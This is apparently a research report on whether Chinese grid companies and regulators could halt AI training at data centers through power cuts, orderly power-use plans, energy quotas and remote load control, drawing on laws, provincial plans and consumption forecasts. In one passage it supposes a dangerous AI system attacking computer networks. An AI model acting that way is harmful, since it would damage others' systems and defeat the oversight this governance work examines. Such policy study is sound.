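# Electricity supply and energy quotas as a means of halting Chinese data centers

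## How Chinese data centers get their power, and what a halt would mean

A data center is a building full of servers and the electrical and cooling equipment that keeps them running. Most data centers in China buy their electricity from a public grid run by state-owned companies, and provincial governments have repeatedly ordered large users to stop drawing power. Whether the same authority could stop the training of an AI model depends on law, equipment, and what "stop" means. Training is the long computation that produces a model, which can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months. Inference is using the finished model, for instance to answer a question or write code. Both run on similar machines, sometimes in the same building.

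### The grid companies and the authorities above them

Three companies deliver nearly all the electricity on the Chinese mainland. State Grid, by far the largest, covers most provinces through regional and provincial subsidiaries. China Southern Power Grid serves Guangdong, Guangxi, Yunnan, Guizhou and Hainan. Inner Mongolia Power, which belongs to the regional government rather than the central one, serves western Inner Mongolia, and its network is called Mengxi for short. Each company runs control centers that handle dispatch, the minute-by-minute control of generation, power flows and, in a shortage, load (the power that one user or all users together draw at a given moment).

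Government departments set the policy for the companies that operate the switches. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is the central government's economic-planning ministry, and the National Energy Administration, under the NDRC, plans and supervises the power sector. Provinces and cities have their own development and reform commissions and energy or industry departments, which direct power use locally.

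Chinese authorities can cut electricity use quickly through orderly power use (有序用电), the official term for planned, compulsory cuts to listed users during a shortage. Dual control works more slowly, over years. Beijing sets each province targets for total energy use and for energy use per unit of GDP, and the province passes them down to projects and firms as energy quotas. Carbon emissions targets are now replacing these energy targets. There is also demand response, in which users volunteer to reduce or shift their consumption at the grid operator's request in return for payment.

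Chinese computing companies depend on the grid more than their American rivals do. In Yicai Global's *China's Power-Hungry AI Data Centers Could Help Ease Grid Strain, Experts Say*, Liao Yu of the China-Germany Innovation Alliance says that Chinese companies generally rely on the grid and may not need their own energy specialists. He says Apple, Amazon, Google and Microsoft each have 200 to 300 people working on energy.

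### From the power plant to the chip

Servers in Zhangjiakou, a city in northern Hebei with many data centers, may run on electricity from a wind farm. A dispatcher can order the wind farm to produce less, but the grid pools the output of all its plants, so the order would not cut power to the data centers in particular. High-voltage lines carry the power from plants to users, in some parts of China over very long distances. According to 李 (2026), in *算力用电年均新增一千亿度以上，怎么接住？*, a China Youth Daily report on a National Energy Administration briefing, the country has 25 ultra-high-voltage direct-current lines in operation, with a combined capacity of more than 340 GW. Disconnecting one of these lines would certainly reduce supply, but to a whole region at once.

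The next point is the substation, where transformers lower the voltage. Large data centers connect to substations at 220 kilovolts or above. If a substation feeds only one computing campus, the grid company can disconnect the campus there without affecting anyone else, but if it also feeds a town, the town loses power too. After the substation comes the customer's own supply line, which has a meter and a circuit breaker. This is the last point the grid company controls and the most selective, since opening the breaker cuts off only that customer.

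The data center owns the equipment behind the meter. Its transformers feed banks of batteries, which power the servers for the seconds or minutes until diesel generators start, so opening a breaker on the grid side does not by itself stop the servers. Some of the power goes to cooling and electrical losses rather than to the servers. The usual measure of this overhead is power usage effectiveness (PUE), total energy use divided by the energy that the computing equipment uses. *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* (Yuan, 2025) gives a Chinese average of 1.48 at the end of a three-year efficiency plan that began in 2021, so about a third of the electricity went to something other than computing. A site that loses its cooling soon has to shut down its servers, even if they still have power.

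The last control point is software. A data center's operator can cap the power of each chip or pause particular jobs, but the grid company cannot. Wang Zesen, who works at the research institute of State Grid Jibei, State Grid's northern Hebei subsidiary, told Yicai Global that grid operators can monitor meters and substations but cannot see the computing inside. A grid company that wanted to stop training but spare inference would therefore need the data center's cooperation, or would have to cut power to both.

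A site cannot draw power until it has a connection, and Wang puts the wait for one at 220 kilovolts or above at three to five years even in the fastest case. Zhao, Fan and Han report in *China's AI Boom Is Rewiring Its Power Grid* that builders can finish a large computing center in only 8 to 24 months. Refusing or delaying a connection is therefore a strong way to prevent a new data center, but it cannot stop one that already runs. Some newer sites also have a direct green-power connection, a dedicated line from a wind or solar plant that bypasses the public grid. These are still few; 李 counts 12 approved projects for computing facilities nationwide by the end of September 2026. The first to operate, in Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia, has 300 MW of wind and solar with 45 MW of storage.

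### How much electricity, now and in 2030

China's computing centers used 170 terawatt-hours (TWh, billions of kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, or 1.6% of national use, according to official figures reported by 李. S&P Global gives the national total as 10,368 TWh. The centers' average load was therefore about 19 GW, on a system with 4,130 GW of generating capacity. The National Energy Administration expects them to use 800 TWh a year by 2030, around 6% of the total. 聯合新聞網's *新興產業推升需求 陸每年新增三個上海用電量* reports, citing the same agency, that computing would then account for about 17% of the yearly growth in demand, with traditional industry still contributing considerably more.

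Other forecasts for 2030 start below 300 TWh. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie's *China's AI boom to drive data centre power demand to 774 TWh* gives the forecast closest to the official number, 774 TWh, which China Daily's *Data center electricity consumption to nearly quadruple by 2030* (2026) also reported in September. A year earlier, the firm's base case was 479 TWh, according to Flowers and Thompson's *Powering China's data centres*. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, expects 500 TWh, or 700 TWh if AI grows explosively. The lowest forecasts are in *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030*, by the consultancy Rystad Energy, and *Energy demand from AI*, by the International Energy Agency.

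| Forecast | Starting point | 2030 | Share of national use in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Energy Administration, in 李 | 170 TWh (2025) | 800 TWh | about 6% |
| Wood Mackenzie, August 2026 | about a quarter of the 2030 figure | 774 TWh | 6% |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, in Zhao and colleagues | 196 TWh (2025) | 500 to 700 TWh | up to 5.3% |
| Range of estimates in Yuan, April 2025 | 100 to 200 TWh (2025) | 400 to 600 TWh | not given |
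| Wood Mackenzie in mid-2025, in Flowers and Thompson | not given | 479 TWh | not given |
| Rystad Energy | about 124 TWh (2025), from a share of 1.2% | about 290 TWh, from its share and growth rate | 2.3% |
| IEA | about 103 TWh (2024), from its growth figures | about 280 TWh | not given |

The estimates differ partly because forecasters count different things. CKGSB, a Beijing business school, points out that some include only server facilities while others add networks and other digital infrastructure. The National Energy Administration's series for "internet data services" shows 49.4 TWh used in the first half of 2026, which an official of the China Electricity Council told China Daily was close to the total for all of 2024. Yet Caixin Global's *AI Boom Puts Pressure on China's Power Grid* (2025) gives 140 TWh for data centers in 2024, nearly three times as much. The same article calls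 a forecast of 400 TWh for 2035 "around four times" the 2024 level, which implies about 100 TWh for 2024. Yuan found Chinese government sources that give 200 TWh for 2020 and 77 TWh for 2022. Consumption cannot have fallen that much during a building boom, so the two figures must measure different things.

Better disclosure would help, but Tang notes in *4 trends to better understand China's data centers and their electricity demand* that technology companies usually publish only their overall energy use, with no separate figure for data centers. Even State Grid's own researchers give a wide range, putting AI-related electricity use at 4% to 6.6% of the national total in 2030, according to *5年翻3倍，AI爆发的底气，藏在绿电里* (2026), a report by 央视财经, the state broadcaster's finance channel.

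The assumed growth rate probably matters more than the definitions. Going from 170 to 800 TWh in five years requires growth of about 36% a year, slightly below the 39.5% that the main computing hubs averaged over the past three years. Rystad assumes 19%, half the rate it finds for the past five years, which would turn 170 TWh into only about 400. The "internet data services" series rose 44% in the first half of 2026, which supports the higher forecasts, but half a year of data is weak evidence about 2029.

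Data centers are a small load on China's national grid overall but a very large one in a few places. These figures don't show that the grid needs data centers or that its operators would find them hard to single out.

### Where the clusters are

In 2022 the government launched "East Data, West Computing" (东数西算), a plan to move data processing from the crowded eastern provinces to western regions with more land, wind and sun. The plan has eight national hubs: Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, the Yangtze River Delta, the Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao Greater Bay Area, Chengdu-Chongqing, Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia. Wood Mackenzie expects them to hold over 70% of capacity. Five are in State Grid's territory and two, Guizhou and the mainland side of the Greater Bay Area, are in China Southern's. Inner Mongolia's best-known cluster, Ulanqab, is on the Mengxi grid. A nationwide halt would therefore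 need all three grid companies to act, and the one that runs the Mengxi grid answers to a regional government that has committed heavily to computing. Ulanqab had signed contracts for 109 computing-center projects by October 2026, according to 李.

The western hubs are growing fastest. Electricity use in the Inner Mongolia hub rose by an average of 66.5% a year over three years, against 33.3% in Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, according to *首份AI及能源發展年度報告 全國算力用電量年均增逾千億度* in the Hong Kong newspaper am730. Wood Mackenzie expects training to go west, because it tolerates delay, and inference to stay near its users in the east. But much of the load will remain in the east for some time. In the firm's 2025 forecast, Hebei, Shanghai and Zhejiang together accounted for 148 of the 479 TWh in 2030.

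Few of China's data centers are relevant to large-scale training. Yuan gives 449 data centers at the end of 2023. By the end of 2025, China had built 42 AI computing centers with more than 10,000 chips each, according to am730. Ten thousand recent chips, with their cooling, probably draw 10 to 20 MW, an ordinary load for an industrial customer. The largest campuses draw far more.

Data centers already use a large share of the power in some Chinese cities. Zhao and colleagues report that computing makes up 26.2% of the load on the local grid in Datong, an old coal city in Shanxi, and that data centers take nearly 30% of Zhangjiakou's power. Dropping that much load without warning is dangerous. In July 2024, a thunderstorm in northern Virginia disturbed the grid voltage, and around 60 data centers switched to backup power at once. About 1,500 MW of load disappeared within seconds, and the grid's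 frequency jumped. A Chinese dispatcher shutting down a whole cluster would therefore have good reason to do it in steps.

### Four meanings of a halt

"Halting" a data center can refer to any of these outcomes:

1. Lower power: the site keeps running but draws less.
2. Suspension: a training run stops for hours or days and resumes later.
3. A dark site: the data center does no computing for weeks.
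4. Termination: the developer abandons the model and does not resume the work anywhere.

Lower power has the clearest recent precedent. 李 reports that on an evening of peak demand in August 2026, State Grid asked data centers in northern Hebei for help, and 11 of them voluntarily freed more than 100 MW within about 10 minutes. Such a reduction slows or postpones some computing but need not stop any particular job. A lower meter reading also does not prove that less computing took place overall. In a December 2025 test described by Zhao and colleagues, a control platform in Shanghai identified inference tasks on 104 AI processors and moved them to Fujian province within three minutes. Load in Shanghai fell by 50 kilowatts while the work continued in Fujian.

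Suspending a training run requires the chips working on it to stop. Hardware fails often in large clusters, so developers prepare for interruptions by regularly saving a checkpoint, a copy of the run's state from which training can resume. If the power suddenly goes out, they lose whatever the chips computed since the last checkpoint, plus the time it takes to restart. They lose less if they have warning or enough battery power to save once more.

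A complete loss of power costs the developer much more, since its expensive chips earn and produce nothing until power returns. It also requires more from the authorities, who would have to keep the site disconnected from the grid for longer than its generators have fuel, and accept that every other customer in the building loses service too. The developer could try to move the training run, but it would need free chips at another site and a way to transfer the training data, which can be bulky. An executive at a computing provider told Zhao and colleagues that sending a full training dataset from east to west over the network might take months, and that companies sometimes transport hard drives instead. Drives sent by truck would arrive well before a power cut of several weeks ended.

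A power cut alone cannot end a project, because it leaves the stored model intact. A model is a set of numbers in files, and disks and solid-state drives keep their contents without electricity. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a single drive. A checkpoint for resuming training is several times larger but still portable. A developer with a copy in another city does not need access to the building that lost power. To end the project through electricity, the authorities would have to withhold power from every site with enough chips to load the checkpoint and carry on, for as long as the developer wanted to continue.

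## What the written rules allow: who may order a cut, and who is protected

Chinese electricity law generally requires grid companies to keep customers supplied. They may disconnect a customer only for a reason the rules recognise, and almost all of these reasons concern electricity itself, such as a shortage, a fault, repairs, an unpaid bill or meter tampering. An official who wanted to stop a training run would have to use one of these reasons or find legal authority in another law.

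### From the Electricity Law to the grid company

The basic statute is the Electricity Law, *中华人民共和国电力法（2018年修正）*, which the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress amended in 2018. Under Article 29, a supplier must serve its users without interruption while generation and the grid are working normally. It may interrupt supply for repairs, lawful rationing, a user's breach of the rules on power use, or similar reasons, but it must notify the user beforehand. A supplier that cuts power without notice owes compensation for the loss, and the staff responsible for a serious unlawful cut face disciplinary action, which gives them a personal reason to want a written order. Article 21 also forbids anyone to interfere unlawfully with dispatch, so a mayor who telephoned the control room to order a cut would have a weak legal basis for doing so.

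The Regulations on Power Supply and Use, *电力供应与使用条例(2019年3月2日修正版)*, issued by the State Council, China's cabinet, set the notice periods for repairs. They also require local power departments to plan electricity use in line with national industrial policy, with priority for key users. After a fault, the grid company cuts off users in an order settled in advance and restores supply as soon as it can.

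The city government of Nantong, in Jiangsu, has published such an order. Its *南通电网2022年度事故限电序位表* (2022) lists each line's substation, load in megawatts and main users. The first entries are dedicated lines to steel, materials and port-machinery firms, most of them drawing less than 10 MW. On paper, then, an emergency cut can single out one customer if that customer has its own line.

A third set of rules, the Grid Dispatch Regulations, binds the control centers. According to the summary by InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law, nobody may distribute or consume more power than the plan allows. The department that issued the plan must approve any change to it, so dispatchers carry out an allocation they did not set.

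Most of the detailed rules are in the Load Management Measures, the NDRC's *电力负荷管理办法（2023年版）* (2023). They took effect on 1 October 2023 for five years, so the NDRC must renew or replace them by autumn 2028. They define orderly power use as applying only to a foreseeable shortage that remains after the authorities have tried extra generation, market purchases, demand response and emergency dispatch.

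Each year the provincial power department has the grid company draft a plan, and the provincial government agrees to it. Cities and counties then list the users and the load each must give up. During a shortage, the provincial department reports to the provincial government and starts the plan. The grid company then draws up a schedule each day, files it with the department and notifies the users.

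The province gives the order to begin, and the NDRC and the National Energy Administration receive a report. Article 4 puts the NDRC in charge of load management nationally, so Beijing could presumably instruct a province to act, but the Measures contain no procedure for a national order against a particular firm.

These are the main grounds for a cut under the Law, the Regulations and the Measures:

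| Reason | Who decides | Notice | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned repairs | Grid company | 7 days | For losses, if the company gave no notice |
| Unplanned repairs | Grid company | 24 hours, to important users | For losses, if the company gave no notice |
| Fault in a power plant or the grid | Grid company, in an order settled in advance | No fixed period | For losses from an operating accident, except in cases of force majeure or the user's own fault |
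| Foreseeable shortage (orderly power use) | Provincial power department, after reporting to the provincial government | At least one day | None in the Measures, though a city may pay |
| Shortage too large for the plan, after extreme weather or a disaster | Power departments, with the provincial government's consent | None required | None in the Measures |
| User ignores an orderly cut | Grid company, which must report to the government before it stops supply altogether | An order to comply | None; the user bears the consequences |
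| Serious misuse of electricity | Power department or grid company | A warning or the state's set procedure | None |
| Bill more than 30 days overdue | Grid company | A demand for payment | None |

The Measures restrict what a user takes from the grid but not how it uses its own power, and they encourage the use of that power during a shortage. Under Article 24, users with batteries are asked to discharge them at the peak, and Article 26 requires factory-owned coal plants and emergency standby generators to run whenever dispatchers ask. It is unclear whether "standby generators" includes a data center's diesel generators. Either way, a data center that switched to diesel for the evening would presumably comply in full while its servers kept training models.

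### The order of steps, and the two priority lists

Article 15 prescribes three steps in a fixed order. Users first shift their load to another time of day, usually without consuming less in total. If that is not enough, they reduce or stop load at the peak. The authorities may ration only after these two steps, which means limiting some or all of a user's demand for set hours. A developer could comply with the first step by pausing a training run in the evening and resuming it at midnight.

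The planners must give priority to six classes of use:

- emergency command centers, the main party, government and military offices, and users that matter to national security and social order, such as broadcasting, telecommunications, transport and prisons;
- the safety load of chemical plants, mines and similar sites where an outage could kill people or wreck equipment;
- venues for major events, hospitals, financial institutions and schools;
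- water, heat and energy utilities;
- homes, and farm uses such as irrigation and fertiliser production;
- key national projects and military industry.

Five classes of user are the first to lose power: projects built or under construction in breach of the rules, firms in industries the state wants to shrink or close, firms that exceed mandatory limits on energy use per unit of product, decorative lighting, and other heavy users with high emissions or poor efficiency.

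Data centers appear on neither list, so their protection depends largely on who owns the building. China's telecom operators run data centers and could claim the protection for telecommunications. A bank's data center could qualify under "financial institutions", and a site in one of the eight national computing hubs might count as a key national project. A private AI company renting a hall in an ordinary commercial building has no obvious place among the six protected categories. A hall built without the proper approvals belongs on the restricted list, so a province looking for a lawful way to cut power to a particular site first would do well to start by checking its approvals.

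Protected users get priority, but they can still be cut. Article 15, however, forbids the authorities to abuse rationing or to impose indiscriminate cuts in the name of energy-saving targets. The NDRC presumably wrote that ban because some local governments had tried this, and the shortages of 2021 are the obvious background.

### Shanghai's plans, 2021 to 2025

Shanghai publishes its plans in unusual detail. Its Commission of Economy and Informatization issued *2021年四季度及迎峰度冬上海市有序用电方案* (2021) that November, for a winter in which it feared a gap of up to 4.5 GW against a peak of 34.5 GW. The plan covered 7 GW of controllable load and about 126,700 users, of whom 92,100 were commercial and the rest industrial. It had 20 sub-plans in four levels, numbered backwards, so that Level IV came first and Level I last:

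| Level | Method | Load | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| IV | Demand response and cuts agreed by contract | 1.6 GW | 12 hours |
| III | Temporary cuts by remote control | 3.5 GW | 30 minutes |
| II | Commercial users reduce load at the peak; city lights go off | 0.8 GW | 24 hours |
| I | Shifted hours, rotating closures and stoppages | 1.1 GW | not given (for gaps forecast more than 72 hours ahead) |

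Under Level III, the most drastic level, about 25,000 users would be notified, and the grid company would then cut them off remotely in four rounds, 30, 35, 40 and 45 minutes after the notice. The largest round was worth 1.15 GW. Within 45 minutes, the four rounds could have cut half of the load covered by the plan, or roughly a tenth of the expected winter peak. The plan does not break these users down by industry, so they could have included data centers.

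The plan does not name data centers. The closest category is high-voltage users in information services, which have a sub-plan in Level II. That sub-plan would have spread a small cut across the whole sector, totaling 73 MW, or about 1% of the 7 GW. One steelmaker, Baosteel, was assigned a 300 MW cut in Level IV alone. The sub-plan does not give the information services firms' total consumption, but 73 MW is less than the northern Hebei data centers gave up voluntarily on one evening in August 2026.

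The power company needed approval from the Shanghai city government, which has the rank of a province, before carrying out the plan. Users whose supply was cut would get a credit on their electricity bill based on how many kilowatts they lost and for how many hours. The cover letter told the company not to ration anyone outside the "two highs", meaning firms with high energy use and high emissions. That rule is hard to reconcile with the annex, which listed tens of thousands of shops, hotels and offices. An information-service firm could not have told from the document alone whether it faced a cut.

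The lists also change fast. In July of the same year, the commission's summer plan, *2021年上海市迎峰度夏有序用电方案* (2021), covered the same 7 GW with only 47,360 users. It left out important users, city infrastructure and key firms, and had no entry for information services. Four months later, after a national power shortage, the number of users had grown by more than two and a half times.

By 2025 Shanghai had revised its plan to follow the NDRC's Measures, which require six levels, each equal to 5% of the area's record load, for a total of 30%. The levels are now numbered in ascending order. *2025年上海市迎峰度夏有序用电方案* (2025), the summer plan, covers 12.6 GW and 39,400 users. *2025年上海市迎峰度冬有序用电方案* (2025), the winter plan from December, covers 12.9 GW and 42,000 users. Both reprint the national priority lists in an annex under the nickname "six protected, five restricted".

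The rules on how deeply and for how long power can be cut matter more for a training run than the totals do. In Levels I to IV, a user gets at least a day's notice, normally loses no more than half its load, loses it for at most 24 hours at a time, and receives 0.3 yuan per kilowatt-hour. Level II applies to firms whose load in the previous year's season was 4 MW or more, which would include any site with 10,000 AI chips. Level V closes commercial users for at least two days and usually for whole weeks, with three days' notice and no payment. Level VI does the same to industrial users.

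Level V even requires users to turn off all air conditioning, which would stop a data center if anyone applied it to server cooling. But it covers only load that a user can stop without risk to people or public safety and without major economic loss, and the owner of several thousand idle AI chips would surely claim such a loss. All the levels together add up to about 51% of the load of large commercial users as a group, in both summer and winter. Of the four kinds of halt, Shanghai's plan provides for lower power and, at the extreme, suspension of some sites, but it has no step that cuts power to a whole class of users for weeks.

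The city still keeps the fast remote cut of 2021 as a separate emergency reserve for grid accidents and sudden shortfalls. The reserve is 3.7 GW in the summer plan and 3.5 GW in the winter plan.

Both plans mention data centers only as voluntary participants. Shanghai wants 1 GW from a "virtual power plant", software that pools many small loads, batteries and generators and runs them as if they were one power station. The December plan lists data centers as one of its five main resources, along with air conditioning, vehicle charging, storage and industrial load. Participants join under a commercial arrangement and are paid.

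A third document, *关于推进2025年空调负荷调节能力建设的通知* (2025), gives a better hint of where data centers stand in a compulsory cut. In this June notice, the commission set each district a target for controllable air conditioning, based on the air-conditioning load of service-sector users outside the six protected classes, "excluding data centers". The notice gives no reason for the exclusion, but the commission probably did not want to treat cooling that servers depend on like cooling for office comfort. If data centers already belonged to the protected classes, the commission would not have needed to exclude them separately. So Shanghai seems to treat them as ordinary commercial users that deserve some care, which would put the large ones in Level II.

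Individual sites may be better protected than that. Each district draws up a white list of firms whose supply it guarantees, and the grid company monitors key firms without limiting them. The December cover letter gives priority to "strategic emerging industries", small specialist technology firms and firms important for growth, and a company training AI models could make a good case that it belongs in any of these categories. The plans do not name the firms on the white lists, so readers cannot tell from them whether a given data center would lose any power.

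### Shenzhen's plan for 2026

Shenzhen's record load is 24 GW, and its current plan, *深圳市2026年电力负荷管理实施方案*, sets out six steps for cutting load by up to 30% of that, or 7.2 GW. The first 5% comes from demand response. After that, ordinary factories with a steady load take turns closing, two days a week at the second step and six at the sixth, and may keep only their safety load on those days. Users that have to run continuously but can reduce load for a short time cut a set share instead, at least 20% at the second step and 40% at the fifth and sixth.

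Data centers do not appear by name, but the description of the second group, which includes commercial users, fits them well. A data center in that group would lose between a fifth and two fifths of its load for most of a severe shortage. From the fourth step onwards, the city may also make such users close for one full day a week.

The grid company first relies on users to follow the schedule, then limits individual users remotely, and as a last resort opens the switch on a whole line. Shanghai's plans rule out this last measure with the slogan "limit power, don't pull the switch". Shenzhen's plan imposes a 48-hour restriction on users who ignore the schedule after reminders by text message and telephone. Commercial users and the hundred largest industrial firms get two rounds of official persuasion before the company cuts their power. Two days without power is about the harshest penalty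 the plan prescribes for a named user, apart from ending supply to one that refuses outright.

Shenzhen adds two classes of protected users to the six national ones: firms that supply important goods, and firms at "key links" of important industrial and supply chains. This wording gives the city a good deal of discretion. If it regards AI computing as a key link, its data centers will be among the last to lose power in a shortage, and the shortage plan would be poorly suited to halting them.

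### Important power users

A data center may also be an "important power user" (重要电力用户), a legal status separate from the yearly plans. It covers users whose loss of power could kill people, cause pollution or large economic or political damage, or disrupt public order. In Guangzhou, the city's power department decides who qualifies. Under the city's 2023 regulation on power supply and use, *广州市供用电条例*, these users must have more than one supply line and their own emergency source, or face a fine of up to 100,000 yuan. If the emergency source cannot carry the safety load in a crisis, the grid company must help.

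The general office of the Panjin city government (2023) names data centers in its rules for the oil city in Liaoning, which sort important users into two permanent grades. Grade I covers refineries, chemical plants and others where an outage could be deadly. Grade II includes city-level data centers, telecom operators and the best hospitals, because their failure could cause large economic losses and social disruption. Grade II users need at least two supply circuits and enough emergency power for their whole safety load. The grid company proposes the list each December and the city approves it. A firm outside the usual categories may apply to be included. The entry for data centers refers to "big data" at city level under the supervision of the city's business bureau, so it was probably meant for government computing rather than AI training.

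Important-user status does not exempt a site from cuts under the national rules, which tie it mainly to backup power and notice of repairs. But Shanghai left important users out of its cuts in summer 2021 and promised them priority again in 2025. The status makes a site harder to halt because it puts the site later in the order of cuts and requires it to have equipment to withstand one.

Local definitions of "safety load" also differ. In Guangzhou it means the load needed to protect people and property on the premises. Panjin's definition includes load whose loss would badly damage production equipment or cause major direct economic loss. A data center operator could try to classify its servers as safety load under wording like Panjin's. If it succeeded, it could not connect them to the remote-control system, because the NDRC's Measures forbid users to connect their safety load to it.

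### A cut for a reason other than a shortage

If a province learned that a model in training was dangerous while the grid had power to spare, orderly power use would not apply, because the 2023 definition requires a foreseeable shortage "or similar circumstances" and then a failure to balance supply and demand. The older wording also covered emergencies, a term the 2023 edition dropped. Local rules based on the NDRC's 2011 measures, such as Fengdu County's *丰都县有序用电管理办法* (2013) and Panjin's *盘锦市2020年有序用电方案* (2020), allowed compulsory cuts "in shortages, emergencies and similar circumstances", so an official could have argued that a dangerous model qualified as an emergency.

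The rules on illegal use fit no better, because they concern how a user takes electricity. The Electricity Law lets the authorities suspend supply to a user who endangers the power system or disrupts the order of power supply. The Regulations list the acts that count: exceeding the contracted capacity, changing the category of use without permission, tampering with meters or load-control devices, and connecting a private generator without consent. A developer with an accurate meter and a valid contract breaks none of these rules by training a dangerous model.

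One item on the list could be used to halt a data center. It bars users from exceeding the power the plan allots them, and the power department makes the plan in accordance with industrial policy. If Beijing changed its policy on AI, a department could reduce a data center's allotment and treat any use above it as a violation, which in serious cases justifies stopping supply. This would be slow and somewhat contrived, but it would not require anyone to pretend there was a shortage.

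Other agencies can order a cut if another law gives them the authority. Under Guangzhou's regulation, an enforcement agency that lawfully decides to stop a firm's power must serve the firm with a written decision stating the scope and starting time, and notify the grid company, which must then cooperate. Article 70 of the national Work Safety Law, for example, lets the safety regulator tell the power company to cut the supply when a firm with a major accident hazard defies an order to stop work and an accident is a real danger. That would cover a battery room about to catch fire. Dangerous behavior by a model is not a workplace hazard in the usual sense, though a regulator under pressure might stretch the term. Guangzhou also bars the supplier from harming other customers or public safety when it interrupts supply, so a data center that shared its line with a hospital would be difficult to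 cut off, whatever the legal basis.

The Emergency Response Law is the most promising route. China revised it in June 2024, and the new version took effect that November. *Emergency Response Law (Revision)* (Wei, 2024) sets the final text beside the two public drafts that preceded it. The law applies to sudden events that cause or may cause serious harm to society and call for emergency measures, so a government need not wait for the damage. It covers four kinds of event: natural disasters, accidents, public health events and "social security incidents", a term for threats to public order such as riots and terrorist attacks. Since its first version in 2007, the law has let the government handling a social security incident control the supply of electricity within a specified area.

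An AI system that was attacking computer networks would probably count as an accident or a social security incident. A training run that only worried experts would be harder to classify that way, because nothing sudden would have happened yet. The power over electricity applies to an area, so it suits a separate campus much better than one floor of a shared building.

The energy sector's own emergency rules add little. The State Council's 2011 regulation on power safety accidents covers accidents in generating electricity or running the grid, so it would apply to a dangerous AI system only if the system disrupted the grid. The Energy Law of 2024 calls for an energy emergency mechanism, but its stated purpose is to secure supply.

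The written rules record who should decide and in what order, but they don't show how much the lack of a clear ground for a cut would matter in practice. That depends on whether officials follow the rules under pressure, and whether a grid company would refuse an order that had no proper basis. Provinces forced cryptocurrency mines off the grid in 2021 as a matter of policy, which suggests that a firm decision from above can achieve a lot even without a shortage. The totals in the plans are only intentions, even though the Measures require a drill before every summer and winter.

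A data center that believed a power cut was unlawful could sue for damages under its supply contract or file a complaint. Anyone may report a supplier to the National Energy Administration or its local offices under the Power Supply Supervision Measures, as revised by the NDRC in 2024. Under the Electricity Law, complaints about interrupted supply go to the local power department, which also starts the cuts during a shortage.

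## How a cut is carried out: dispatch and remote load control

A Chinese grid company can reduce a customer's load in several ways. Automatic equipment can disconnect circuits within a fraction of a second to protect the grid. Staff at a load management center, the grid company's office for controlling demand, can remotely switch off circuits on the customer's premises. They can also text or telephone the customer, whose staff then turn down the machines. If none of this works, a dispatcher can open the breaker on the customer's supply line.

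### From the control center to the breaker

Jiangsu's Development and Reform Commission sets out the chain in unusual detail in *关于开展负荷快速响应能力建设工作的通知* (2026), a draft notice on loads that can drop within half an hour. It applies to users who sign up for payment, and data centers may take part. The steps are:

1. The provincial control center finds a sudden shortfall that spare power plants cannot cover. It works out how much load must go and for how long, and reports to the provincial commission.
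2. The commission decides whether to call on users whose equipment the grid company controls directly or on users who reduce load themselves.
3. Software at the provincial load management center ranks the users, and the center sends the list to its city and county counterparts.
4. The local center sends a command to the directly controlled equipment, or a text message to at least two people at each of the other firms.
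5. A terminal or energy management system on the premises carries out the command. At a firm that controls its own load, staff do it.
6. The centers watch the load and release the users once the control center reports that the shortage has eased.

A command must reach the equipment within 10 seconds, which leaves most of the half hour for people to decide and for machines to wind down. People start the process and choose the type of user, while software ranks the users and sends the messages. Jiangsu plans to link the load management system to the dispatch system later, so that a dispatcher's order would automatically generate the list of users.

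The command often passes through the customer's own software. The draft requires that software to prioritize the grid's commands over conflicting ones, but an operator determined to keep computing could ignore the rule. The load management center would notice that the load had not fallen, and the Jiangsu draft then allows the power to be cut remotely or switched off on site.

When a shortage is foreseeable, preparations for compulsory cuts start days ahead. Under Shenzhen's 2026 plan, on Thursday afternoon Guangdong's provincial grid company, part of China Southern, sends each city its targets for the coming week. The Shenzhen Power Supply Bureau lists the users by 17:30 on Friday. It settles each day's cuts by 15:00 the day before and notifies the users. At 9:00 on the day of the cuts, it revises the districts' targets.

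The city's control center issues an orange signal if supply falls short during the day, and a red one if a gap remains after paid volunteers have reduced their load. After a red signal, the bureau has 30 minutes to bring the city's load under its limit, by remote control or by cutting whole lines. If a power plant or transmission line fails and there is no time to organize users, the bureau cuts lines immediately.

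### Automatic shedding in milliseconds

China's grid runs at a frequency of 50 hertz. When a large power plant or an incoming line fails, the remaining generators slow down and the frequency drops. Relays in substations measure the frequency and disconnect lines when it falls below a threshold, without waiting for a dispatcher. This protects the grid but is crude, because everyone on a disconnected line loses power.

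Jiangsu, which imports much of its electricity over long distances, built a more selective system called precise load control. After a serious fault, a master station sends commands through control substations to terminals at individual firms, and the terminals switch off circuits chosen in advance in order of priority. 罗, 李 and colleagues report that the system was in operation and could shed 1 GW within milliseconds and 3.5 GW within seconds. The Jiangsu Society for Electrical Engineering published a technical standard for such systems in 2018.

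These amounts are a small share of Jiangsu's load. Jiangsu Provincial Government's *Jiangsu builds China’s most comprehensive energy-storage management system* (2025) puts the province's record load at 156 GW, so the millisecond system could remove about 0.6% of it and the slower one 2.2%. The systems could still cut power to several large computing campuses if those campuses had the terminals.

Precise load control is a poor tool for halting AI training. It responds to grid faults and can cut power only to circuits already wired into it. Engineers could presumably add a data center and a manual trigger, but officials who had spent hours deciding to stop a training run would gain almost nothing from its speed.

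### How much load the system can reach

The Load Management Measures call for the load management system to gradually cover every user supplied at 6 or 10 kilovolts and above, which would include any large data center. The grid company pays for the platform and the terminals, and users pay for changes to their own switchgear.

Shaanxi's Development and Reform Commission goes further in its draft rules, *陕西省电力负荷管理实施细则*. Every new user at 10 kilovolts or above, except homes, farms, public services and high-risk important users, would need a terminal and a successful trip test before joining the system. Existing users without terminals would follow gradually if they were on the annual list for orderly cuts. A data center with important-user status might therefore be exempt if the province also considered it high-risk.

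Local figures for the reach of these systems mix targets with voluntary capacity. Shenzhen requires its load management system to be able to control at least 20% of the city's record load, but that is a target. In *上海电力供应环境可持续性关键绩效指标报告（2025年度）* (2026), Shanghai's Commission of Economy and Informatization counts 6,668 high-voltage users and 66 aggregators, firms that pool many customers' loads, on its demand-response platform. Together they have registered 6.25 GW of adjustable capacity, 56% more than a year earlier. They take part voluntarily, so the figure does not show how much of their load the grid company could switch off against their will.

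| Measure | Size | Share of record load | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiangsu, precise control within milliseconds | 1 GW | 0.6% | reported capability |
| Jiangsu, precise control within seconds | 3.5 GW | 2.2% | reported capability |
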